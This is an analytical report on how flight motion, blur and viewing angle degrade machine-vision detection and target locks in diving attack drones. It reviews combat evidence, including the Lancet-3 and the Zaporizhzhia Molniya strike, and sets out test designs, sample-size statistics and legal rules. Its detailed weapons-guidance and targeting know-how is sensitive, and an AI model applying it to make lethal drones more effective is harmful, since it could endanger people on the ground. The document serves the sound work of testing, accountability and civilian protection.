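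| Range | Time left | Vehicle length | Growth per frame | Expansion blur 300 pixels out | Blur from a 100°/s turn, as a share of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 16.7 s | 8 pixels | 0.2% | 0.2 pixels | 145% |
| 100 m | 3.3 s | 38 pixels | 1% | 0.9 pixels | 29% |
| 50 m | 1.7 s | 77 pixels | 2% | 1.8 pixels | 15% |
| 25 m | 0.8 s | 154 pixels | 4% | 3.6 pixels | 7% |
| 10 m | 0.3 s | 384 pixels | 11% | 9 pixels | 3% |

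Expansion hardly blurs the target. At 10 metres, each end of the 384-pixel-long vehicle smears by about 6 pixels. Objects off to the side blur more relative to their size. A person half a metre wide, standing five metres to one side, smears by 6% of their width when the drone is 50 metres away and by 30% at 10 metres. Expansion blur is therefore a bigger problem for spotting a bystander than for holding the lock.

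During one exposure, the scene grows by only 0.6% at 50 metres and 3% at 10 metres. Zoom blur cut trackers' success by 68% in the UAV-C tests, but that figure is a poor estimate of the effect in a dive unless the simulated zoom was similarly small.

The formula also assumes that the camera points exactly where the drone is going. A quadcopter leans forward to fly fast, so a camera fixed to its frame often points above or below the flight path. If it points 20 degrees away from the path, the scene expands from a point about 230 pixels from the centre of the picture, and the distance in the formula is the distance from that point.

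The view of the target also changes during the approach. From 50 metres up, a drone looks down at a vehicle 500 metres ahead at an angle of 6 degrees and sees mostly its side or front. If the drone flies level until the vehicle is 50 metres ahead, the angle reaches 45 degrees, and the roof and bonnet fill much of the outline. A template from the start of the approach no longer matches well. A detector trained on pictures taken from the ground may also do worse on the steeper view, even without blur. Military footage may help because FPV video often runs until impact and includes many dives.

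A quadcopter steers by tilting, which rotates a fixed camera even when the target is straight ahead. Following a moving vehicle also requires faster turns as the range shrinks. For a vehicle crossing the drone's path at 10 metres a second, the direction to it changes by about 6 degrees a second at 100 metres and 57 degrees a second at 10 metres. If the camera keeps up, the vehicle stays sharp and only the background blurs, but if it lags, both blur.

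Even so, turns still do the most harm at long range (see the last column of the table). At 500 metres, a turn of about 41 degrees a second moves the vehicle's centre outside a search window four times its width, while at 100 metres the turn must exceed 200 degrees a second. Motion is therefore most likely to spoil recognition early in the approach, although nobody has time to correct the result near the end.

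### The mistakes a dive can contain

A tracker can lose the target and report the loss. A person can then take over if the link is working and a few seconds remain. Without a link, the drone's response depends on how the developer designed the software. A reported loss at least leaves a record that something went wrong.

A tracker can also move its lock to another object without an alert, through the gradual drift described earlier or a sudden match with a lookalike. An operator who notices at 50 metres that the box is on the wrong object has 1.7 seconds, minus any video delay, to understand the picture and react.

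In other cases, the tracker keeps its lock, but the detector identified the object wrongly at the start. If a detector labels a civilian van as a military truck at 500 metres, when it is eight pixels long, a good tracker will follow the van until impact. A tracking test would score that dive as a success. The van becomes much easier to recognise as it grows in the image, but this helps only if the software or a person checks its identity again. A red cross half a metre wide on an ambulance covers about 3 pixels at 100 metres and 6 at 50 metres, so the evidence that should stop an attack may appear with only a second or two left.

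A correctly identified target can become unlawful to attack during the dive, or a civilian can walk into the danger area. The law of war protects people who are clearly surrendering, but a tracker that only follows a soldier won't respond to raised hands, and a detector without a label for surrender can't identify it. Small details also become visible very late. A raised arm 10 centimetres thick is little more than one pixel wide at 50 metres and under 3 pixels wide at 25 metres, when 0.8 seconds remain. An 11-pixel smear across the arm would erase it at either distance.

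Better images alone would not solve this. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that the US company Vals AI found that leading AI systems flagged civilians, medical personnel and ambulances as targets. In one comparison, 14 systems examined the same computer-generated picture. A still picture involves no aircraft movement, so a dive did not cause the mistake, although these systems were not the small detectors that fly on drones.

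Operators also have the least control in the last stretch of the dive, where the software matters most. Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko explain in *Robot war is delayed* that Ukrainian developers adopted machine vision because pilots were losing their video or control link there, through jamming or because hills and the curve of the Earth blocked the signal. The operator may therefore be unable to stop a drone that needs its software to finish the dive.

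### The Lancet-3 and the debris pile

Public evidence about dives in combat consists mostly of interviews, edited video and examinations of wreckage. None of it isolates motion or blur as the cause of a miss.

The clearest published example of a lock apparently going wrong involves the Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes combat footage from late January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locks onto an armoured vehicle, then diverts at the last minute and hits a pile of debris. The Institute, a Washington think tank, gives no cause but places the incident among reported glitches in the Lancet's automatic lock in late 2023 and early 2024.

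The footage looks as if the lock moved to another object, which a sharp correction just before impact could have caused. But it would look much the same if the operator took over and steered badly, if jamming interrupted the control link, or if something broke on the aircraft. The software may not have been steering. Lancet videos from that period showed a box around the target and the words "target locked". Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t*, from February 2024, points out that video alone can't show whether the software was guiding the drone or only highlighting the target for its operator.

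By then, the box and the message had disappeared from new Lancet videos. The journalist David Hambling noticed this and concluded that Russia had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Three drone specialists told Breaking Defense that this was plausible, though one, Alexander Kott, had seen no independent confirmation and doubted that any could exist. Russia could instead have kept the software and hidden the markings.

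The Lancet itself stayed in use. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) cites strikes and continuous upgrades into early 2026, including better video transmission. He also cites a Russian claim of a 77.7% hit rate by mid-2024. If that rate applied to the roughly 2,800 strikes open-source trackers had documented by then, more than 600 Lancets missed. The claim doesn't separate dives steered by software from dives steered by hand, and Ruzic notes that secrecy limits public checks on failure rates. Neither the hit rate nor a single video is therefore enough to establish whether the lock was reliable or later became so.

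### Ukrainian training grounds and combat

Ukrainian accounts cover many more flights, though in less detail. The journalists Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko talked to developers, manufacturers, soldiers and officials about FPV drones with machine vision. They found that the drones performed excellently on training grounds but had mixed results in battle.

One manufacturer, who had tested the technology for almost two years, said it worked normally on long-range winged drones but less well on quadcopters. Crews often struggled to get a quadcopter close enough to lock on, the software followed moving targets poorly, and FPV cameras were too weak for recognising targets at 500 metres. Ihor Raikov, a platoon commander, said Russian troops hid so well that only a person could pick them out. Another operator said jamming could stop the drone before it reached the target.

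Soldiers interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* described similar trouble in 2025. Bohdan, a pilot, said the software handled moving targets badly, such as a vehicle on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit, said that trees confused it and that it could mistake puddles with a metallic reflection for vehicles. In one operation near Kharkiv, his team switched the software on only after a first drone had hit a hidden vehicle. Volkov found it most useful on targets that were already burning and easy to see.

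Motion could contribute to several of these failures, but most have a simpler explanation. A vehicle at 500 metres is hard to recognise through a wide lens even in a perfectly sharp picture. Mistaking a puddle for metal is a classification error that can happen without blur, though blur might make it more likely.

The trouble with moving vehicles is more consistent with drone motion as the cause. The vehicle's own travel causes little blur, but following it makes the drone turn and tilt, which can blur the image or move the target out of the search window. Slow processing, a tracker that predicts the vehicle's path badly, or a vehicle that goes behind a rise would also cause a miss. Neither the pilots nor the manufacturer said which of these they had seen.

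The difference between training-ground and combat results is some evidence against blur as the main cause, because a quadcopter vibrates and tilts in both places. Motion could explain the difference only if combat flights were rougher or darker than the tests. This is quite possible, since crews may fly with heavier loads and worn propellers, in poor light, and against drivers who swerve. But combat also adds camouflage, jamming, smoke and hurried pilots. A successful test against a visible car on an open road can't show which of these factors matters, because it leaves out most of them at once.

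Poor preparation is another rival explanation. Viktor Sakharchuk, chief executive of the Ukrainian developer Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that large-scale use began in March 2024 and interest had fallen sharply by June. He said a company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, military units had set them up badly, and soldiers had concluded that guidance didn't work. Sakharchuk has a commercial reason to blame a competitor. Still, Oleksandr Soloshchenko, chief engineer at the drone maker General Cherry, separately told Kazantsev and Miroshnychenko that pilots need extra training and engineers have to adapt the software to each set of components.

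Developers reject the conclusion that the technology has failed. VGI-9, which makes guidance software for FPV drones, said that many of Ukraine's more than 40 development teams had shown the army unfinished products and damaged the whole market's reputation. It insisted that systems like its own already destroyed targets and saved soldiers' lives. Soloshchenko said that the technology had proved effective and would keep improving, and that the manufacturers were working mainly on better cameras. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, agreed that the systems worked at the front and said the state was buying them, but admitted that camera quality was a weakness.

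These claims come from sellers and a sponsor, but an anonymous operator with no product to sell gave them qualified support. The operator's unit used guidance because a drone without it was much less likely to hit once the link failed. Doing better than a drone with no steering is a low standard, and a system can meet it while still hitting the wrong object fairly often.

### From doubtful in 2025 to widespread in 2026

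The Institute for the Study of War's June 2025 judgement that neither side was using AI drones at scale is now out of date for the final stretch of flight. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range FPV quadcopters began getting AI targeting on a large scale in 2025. Longer-range winged drones followed in 2026, and from that spring they repeatedly struck Russian supply convoys. Convoys move, so the old complaint about moving targets can't apply to every system in use today. We can't tell from the strikes how many drones missed, or whether the hits came mostly on straight roads in good light.

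CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two, because more of them reach the target area. A unit could see that improvement even if recognition during the dive did not improve.

Some forces avoid jamming by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), these drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable has no radio signal to jam, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. Many pilots can therefore still see a mistake late in the dive, though they have no more time to react than anyone else. Cables are also simple and dependable, so their popularity doesn't prove that machine vision works badly.

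Software that chooses its own target has also had at least one reported success. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that bombed a target it had selected, with the help of a map that people had drawn. One success is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and a drone that drops a bomb may not have to dive.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

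On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. *The New York Times* reported in August that the drone had selected its own final target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone using an autonomous system.

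Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators think no operator was steering the drones in the attack, partly because they had cameras but no antennas for a control link. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The memory of one was unencrypted, and experts found in it terrain pictures for navigation and code that they said showed which types of object the drone would attack.

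This is fairly strong evidence that nobody was flying the drone by radio at the end. The evidence that it had selected particular propane tanks is weaker, because it depends on what Ukrainian officials and experts say the code contained. Meduza also notes that the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, though reporters saw and photographed parts from two others. The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, may overstate the drone's autonomy, because people had chosen the petrol station and the software reportedly chose only what to hit there.

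The drone never reached the tanks. The Insider reports that it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded close by. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) describes it hitting a wall and scattering fragments. The detector may have recognised the tanks correctly and the flight software then failed to avoid the wall. A turn may also have blurred the picture so that the drone lost the tanks, or wind or damage may have pushed it off course. No public account gives evidence to show which of these happened.

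More accurate recognition might not have saved anyone, because an explosion at the propane tanks of a working petrol station could easily have killed at least as many people. Tests of whether a drone keeps tracking the right object through a dive don't measure whether people chose a lawful target, or whether the software can detect who is standing beside the target.

Where a drone comes down is also poor evidence about its recognition software. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be*, reports a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, about drones that attack wherever they are after losing their course. A car burning in a street far from any military site could have been hit by such a drone, but the cause could also be a lock on the wrong target, a deliberate attack or an interception.

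Recordings from the aircraft would be much better evidence. An investigator would need the last frames, the exposure times, the gyroscope readings and the tracker's confidence score for each frame, all timestamped against the same clock. The warhead normally destroys these records, but some of the Molniya drones in the Zaporizhzhia attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact. The published findings from their computers cover maps and code but not recorded video.

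## Testing recognition under flight motion

Testers can use an unarmed aircraft to collect recordings that a warhead would destroy. They need to find out how often the detector and tracker fail under the aircraft's actual motion, and whether the operator or the software notices in time.

### Measuring the motion first

Before anyone runs the recognition software, a crew flies the aircraft as they would on a mission, with a dummy weight in place of the warhead and, on some flights, worn propellers. The aircraft logs its angular rate, vibration and speed, the exposure time and gain of each frame, and the range to a target at a surveyed position.

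The vibration log needs a fast gyroscope, because recording a 600-hertz vibration correctly takes more than 1,200 readings a second, about seven times as many as Lamaka and colleagues' gyroscope took. The gyroscope should sit on the camera, not the flight controller, and its clock must be synchronized with the camera's. Testers can align the two clocks by matching turns in the video to turns in the log.

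Testers can use these records to calculate the target-relative blur in every frame and sort the frames into bands. They then sort the images in their test set the same way. The figures below are invented to show why this matters.

| Target-relative blur | Share of frames in flight | Share of test images | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.1 | 50% | 90% | 0.88 |
| 0.1–0.3 | 25% | 8% | 0.65 |
| 0.3–1 | 15% | 2% | 0.20 |
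| over 1 | 10% | none | unknown |

This detector's overall recall on the test set is 0.85. In flight, it would be about 0.63 if the detector found nothing in the most blurred band, which covers a tenth of the flight. That figure is only a guess, because the test set has no images in that band.

Light and range matter too. Dividing the data into four bands of blur, three of light and four of range gives 48 combinations. Some of these, such as a hard turn at dusk, will have almost no data unless the crew flies them on purpose.

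The most blurred frames are the hardest to label. If people draw boxes only around vehicles they can see, the test omits frames in which blur hides the vehicle, and so overstates recall. Testers can avoid this by putting a satellite-navigation receiver on the vehicle and calculating where it should appear in the frame, or by working out its position from sharp frames just before and after. In good light, a second camera mounted beside the first and set to a very short exposure would also show where the vehicle was.

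### From simulated blur to live firing

No single kind of test covers both the camera and the flight while also allowing enough repetition.

| Test | What it measures well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated blur | The effect of a known blur length on a target of known size | The real sensor and the steering |
| Replayed flight video | Accuracy and speed on real footage | The effect of a tracker's mistakes on the flight path |
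| Camera on a motion table | One movement repeated at many exposures | Changing range, wind and propellers |
| Unarmed dives | The whole system, including wrong-object transfers | The last moments before impact |
| Live firing | The whole flight | Enough repetitions, and people near the target |

Simulated blur is the easiest test to run and repeat. Vinaykumar and Kamasani generate AegisBench's damaged images from fixed random seeds, so anyone with the original images can recreate them exactly. They also check that a measurable property of the images, such as contrast, changes steadily from one severity level to the next. But that property is a poor guide to accuracy. Their simulated smoke and dust reduced contrast almost equally, yet YOLOv11's recall on SARD was 0.39 under one and 0.06 under the other. Testers therefore can't approve a detector by measuring image quality alone.

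Testers who simulate motion blur should check it against real blur. They can take a sharp frame from a flight, blur it by the amount logged for a neighbouring blurred frame, and compare the detector's results on the two. If the detector does much better on frames with simulated blur, its scores in the other simulated tests are probably too high.

Replayed video contains real blur and lets testers run two versions of the software on identical footage. But the camera in the recording follows the target whatever the tracker does, so a replay can't show where a tracker's mistake would have taken the aircraft.

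A motion table is a motorized platform that turns a camera through a programmed movement. Testers can point the camera at a real scene and replay a turn from the flight log a hundred times with different exposures. This separates the effect of motion from that of weather or the pilot. If the tracker's steering commands also drive the table, testers can see whether a small error makes the camera turn away from the target. A table built for turns may be too slow to reproduce motor vibration, because rocking the camera by a tenth of a degree 180 times a second requires very high acceleration. In that case, testers need a separate shaker.

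Dives without a warhead come closest to real use while still allowing repetition. The aircraft locks onto a target, flies at it and pulls up at a set distance. If it pulls up 25 metres away at 30 metres a second, the test misses the last 0.8 seconds. A cheap aircraft can sometimes fly on into a net or a soft target instead.

A dive at a lone car in an empty field can't show whether the tracker's lock would move to another vehicle. Testers should therefore park similar vehicles nearby, add dummies to represent bystanders, and have the target drive behind trees and through shadow. They should also use the turns, loads and light levels found in the flight logs, because straight approaches at noon would mostly test the easiest part of the flight.

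The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that safety rules for testing should account for the different risk to human life when a vehicle has no crew. It also notes that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations (CNAS, 2025), which is a good reason to fly dives even when the replay results look excellent.

Live firing tests the final second and the effect of the warhead, but it destroys the aircraft, usually takes place on a clear range and leaves out real bystanders. A few live shots can confirm that the whole weapon works, but they give a poor estimate of how often it hits the wrong thing.

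### Testing the system as fielded

Testers should choose the operating threshold before the trial and keep it fixed, as AegisBench does. They should also fix the tracker's settings in advance, such as the size of its search window. An engineer who adjusts the threshold or settings after seeing each day's results will get a good score that no crew can reproduce.

Tests need to use the same processor that will fly, in its flight housing and at its flight temperature, because processors often slow down when hot. A tracker tested at 30 frames a second may run at only 10 in flight.

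Compression affects recognition when the software runs on the ground and receives video over a link. Video encoders save data by storing mainly the differences between frames. In a hard turn, almost the whole image changes from one frame to the next, so an encoder with a fixed data limit has to discard more detail just when blur is worst. Software that runs on the drone may receive uncompressed video, so testing it on footage recorded from the link would make it look worse than it is.

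Buyers also need comparable scores, which different makers' own scoring programs don't provide. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore score all three detectors with one program and log the code version and configuration behind every result. An army could do the same and also record a digital fingerprint of the exact model file, since two networks trained on the same pictures can still behave differently.

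Test footage must also be separate from training footage. The version of SARD in AegisBench has 5,755 images, many of them near-duplicates from the same video. If near-duplicates are split between training and testing, the detector can score well by memorizing the scene. Vinaykumar and Kamasani kept related frames together to prevent this. For flight trials, the simplest rule is to keep whole flights together, and preferably whole locations.

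### What to count

The basic measure of a detector is its recall in each band of target-relative blur. False alarms should also be reported for each band, preferably per minute of flight. At 30 frames a second, even one false alarm per thousand frames means almost two a minute.

Average recall does not show how the misses are spread over time. If a detector has a recall of 0.5 and its misses are independent, it has a 97% chance of finding the target at least once in five frames. If all the misses come in a one-second turn, it finds nothing for 30 frames at 30 frames per second. Testers should therefore report the longest gap between detections as well as the average recall.

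Testers should measure how long a tracker takes to regain a lost lock, in both seconds and metres flown. At 30 metres a second, a drone covers 15 metres of its approach in half a second. The results must include runs in which the tracker never regains the target, because leaving them out would make a tracker that recovers either quickly or not at all look better than it is.

Testers should count transfers to a wrong object separately. Suppose tracker A loses the target in 10 of 100 dives and reports every loss, while tracker B loses it in five and switches to another vehicle each time without reporting it. B has the higher success rate, but A is much safer near civilians. Testers should count a transfer even if the tracker later returns to the target, and record how far away the aircraft was when it happened.

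Testers also need to measure whether the system gives a warning or breaks off the dive when its lock is wrong. Suppose the lock is wrong in 10 of 100 dives, and the software warns about eight of those but also about 18 of the 90 correct locks. Only eight of its 26 warnings are then right, and crews may learn to ignore them. Testers need to count both the wrong locks that trigger a warning and the correct ones that do, and record the time left after each useful warning.

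### How many flights and dives

Frames from the same flight resemble one another because they share the same light, target, pilot and background. Statisticians describe this with the within-flight correlation, which is 0 if frames from one flight are no more alike than frames from different flights, and 1 if every frame in a flight gives the same result. The number of independent frames that would carry the same information is:

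effective frames = total frames ÷ (1 + (frames per flight − 1) × correlation)

If 10 flights of 300 frames each have a correlation of 0.3 between frames from the same flight, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 33 independent ones (3,000 ÷ 90.7, where 90.7 is 1 + 299 × 0.3). For a measured recall of 0.80, the margin of error is then about 14 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 if all 3,000 frames are treated as independent.

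Doubling each flight to 600 frames leaves the effective number of frames at 33, but doubling the number of flights raises it to 66. A hundred flights of 30 frames each, the same total of 3,000 frames, give an effective number of about 309. The correlation of 0.3 is only an example, and testers should estimate it from their own flights.

AegisBench's margins of error come from repeatedly drawing random sets of test images. This treats frames from the same video as independent, so the margins on SARD are probably too narrow. A flight trial should draw whole flights at random instead of individual images.

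For a rare event, such as a transfer to the wrong object, even a perfect record may prove little. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean dives in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Twenty dives without an error put the upper limit on the error rate at 14% per dive, with 95% confidence. A tracker that moved to the wrong object in one dive out of 20 on average would still complete such a trial without an error 36% of the time. The table gives the number of dives needed for lower limits.

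| Limit on the true rate | Clean dives needed | Dives needed if one goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20 | 33 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers assume independent dives. If a team flies 20 dives a day for 15 days, and dives on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 dives provide only as much information as about 103 independent ones. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3% instead of 1%. The limit also applies only to the conditions in the trial, so 300 dives without a failure at noon provide very little evidence about performance at dusk.

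Public figures on small munitions usually fall well short of this. If the 80% hit rate reported by the Fourth Law's founder came from 16 hits in 20 flights, the true rate could be from 56% to 94%. With 160 hits in 200 flights, the range would be about 74% to 85%. Even a precise hit rate doesn't separate harmless misses from strikes on the wrong object, or show whether the failures came in hard turns. The 77.7% hit rate claimed for the Lancet has the same weakness.

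### Cheap aircraft and frequent updates

Cheap aircraft make large trials affordable. Destroying 300 airframes at $500 each would cost $150,000, while firing 300 missiles at $200,000 each would cost $60 million. A drone that pulls up and lands can also fly many dives in a day, so the range, staff and labelling will probably cost more than the aircraft.

Software updates can undo this advantage. At 20 dives a day, 300 dives take 15 flying days. If the developer changes the software every three weeks, the trial takes up most of the time between versions, and testing every version in full would take about 5,200 dives a year. Updates may come even faster. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that US guidance on what the Pentagon calls Accelerated Mission Software took effect on 8 September.

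Small trials are also bad at detecting when an update has made performance worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong-object transfers from 5% to 10%, testers would need about 430 dives with each version. Replays are more efficient because both versions process the same frames, and testers need to examine only those where the results differ.

A reasonable compromise is to keep a library of recorded flights, including every known failure, and run each update through all of it on the fielded processor, which might take a night. Testers can then fly a smaller set of dives to check for new steering faults, which replays can't detect. They should repeat the full trial after any change of camera, lens, tracker or detector, because the earlier dives tested a different system. They should also add new flights to the library regularly and withhold some from the developer, because otherwise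 the software will come to fit the recordings.

The airframe can change without an update. A different motor or a heavier battery changes the vibration, and a supplier may switch camera sensors under the same product name. Repeating the short logging flight on a few aircraft from each production batch would catch many of these changes.

### Blur checks and breaking off

Flight trials can also set the limit for a gyroscope-based blur warning by measuring how much blur, as a fraction of target size, makes recall unacceptable. If the limit is 0.3, the blur on a six-metre vehicle exceeds it beyond about 100 metres when the drone turns at 100 degrees a second with a 10-millisecond exposure.

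The gyroscope can't detect a dirty lens, poor focus or the movement of a vehicle being filmed. A program that measures image sharpness can catch some of these problems, but fog or a bare field may also lower its score. Neither check shows that the detector is right, even when the frame is sharp.

After a warning, the software could break off or ask the operator to confirm the target. Asking the operator requires a working link and enough time for a person to look. In a dive at 30 metres a second, a drone that needs half a second to recognise a problem and one second to turn away must begin this process at least 45 metres from the target. Small details such as a red cross may only just be visible at that distance, so some mistakes will become apparent too late for any check to help.

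Breaking off also has risks, because a drone that turns away with a live warhead still has to come down somewhere. Trials should record where each aircraft went after it broke off and how close to the target it could still break off safely. They should also trigger the check on purpose, by smearing the lens or commanding a violent turn, because it may otherwise go untested.

### What the rules require

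The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing, so that weapons work as expected in the field and against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the limits its commander and operator intended must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The directive doesn't mention blur, aircraft motion or image quality, but blur beyond the tested range could reasonably count as exceeding those limits.

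The directive divides weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though software may guide it to them. A drone that holds a pilot's chosen target through the final dive is therefore normally semi-autonomous. It doesn't need the extra approval by senior officials required for most autonomous weapons, but it must still meet the testing requirements. The directive doesn't cover munitions that a person steers by hand all the way, including by wire.

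Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on how people use it. Just Security, a law and policy website, notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. If software loses its lock on one tank and attacks another of the same model, it has arguably selected a target itself, because under the directive a general type of target doesn't count as a specific target group selected by an operator. If the lock transfers to another object during a turn, the attack could also meet the directive's definition of an unintended engagement, since the operator never meant to attack that object.

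The Department of Defense also requires testing after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work, and calls for automated tools wherever feasible. A library of recorded flights would suit this kind of testing well. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms or intended operating conditions change substantially. The directive does not quantify "substantially" or set an acceptable rate of unintended engagements. It also calls for testers to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data, which encourages the frequent updates that make retesting difficult.

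More detailed procedures belong in lower-level documents. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier testing, and a second Department of Defense (2025) guidebook covers autonomous systems. The older US environmental test standard, MIL-STD-810, does include vibration, but its tests mainly check whether equipment survives and keeps working. A camera can pass them while recording images too blurred for its detector.

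On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The deadlines passed on 3 September and 3 October, but as of early December the 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum's definition of robustness includes performance outside intended operating conditions. That would be a good basis for testing recognition under motion more violent than the maker expects.

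Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on a separate effort in Congress. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, warning that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm.

According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight", which comes from JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence publication from November 2024. NATO's AI principles, adopted in 2021, call for testing and assurance throughout a system's life. Both are general commitments that don't specify a blur length or a number of dives for testing.

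Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires member states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Britain, Russia and Ukraine are members. The United States is not, but its directive requires legal reviews when the military acquires or modifies these weapons.

Article 36 doesn't prescribe tests or require states to publish their reviews. But the same treaty prohibits weapons that can't be directed at a specific military target, and a lawyer can hardly judge that without knowing how often the lock moves to something else. A review based only on steady footage would leave out the hardest part of the flight. If trials show that the lock is reliable only in good light or away from other vehicles, the lawyer can recommend limiting the weapon to those conditions.

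### The objection from urgency

Soldiers under attack may reasonably object that they can't wait for 300 dives. A drone that finishes its flight after jamming cuts the link may save the crew from sending another, and every month of delay does some harm. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* makes the broader argument that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from every engagement. Oakley (2026) also argues in *Weapon Systems Testing* that US test policies need updating to support modernization.

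Much of the proposed programme need not cause delay, because logging can run during existing training flights and replays can run overnight. CSIS wants experiments to start now in training and exercises, with analysis after each mission of where the system fails. A force that flies thousands of drones a month could record 300 dives quickly.

Combat recordings can't replace controlled trials. Units tend to save and share videos of hits, the video often stops before impact, and nobody may know what the drone struck after the link failed. Crews also choose when to use the software, so good results may come mostly from easy targets. The recordings are still useful if units keep all of them, including the failures.

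The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the US deputy defence secretary can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver in the Department of Defense's directive covers only senior review and approval, so the directive still requires realistic testing and legal review.

The objection is strongest where a mistake would harm few people. After 20 clean dives, a commander might accept the weapon against armoured vehicles in an evacuated area, knowing that the wrong-object rate could still be as high as 14%. The same evidence would be far too weak for a street with civilian traffic. The commander could allow wider use as the number of clean dives grows, and suspend it after an update until the new version passes its own tests.
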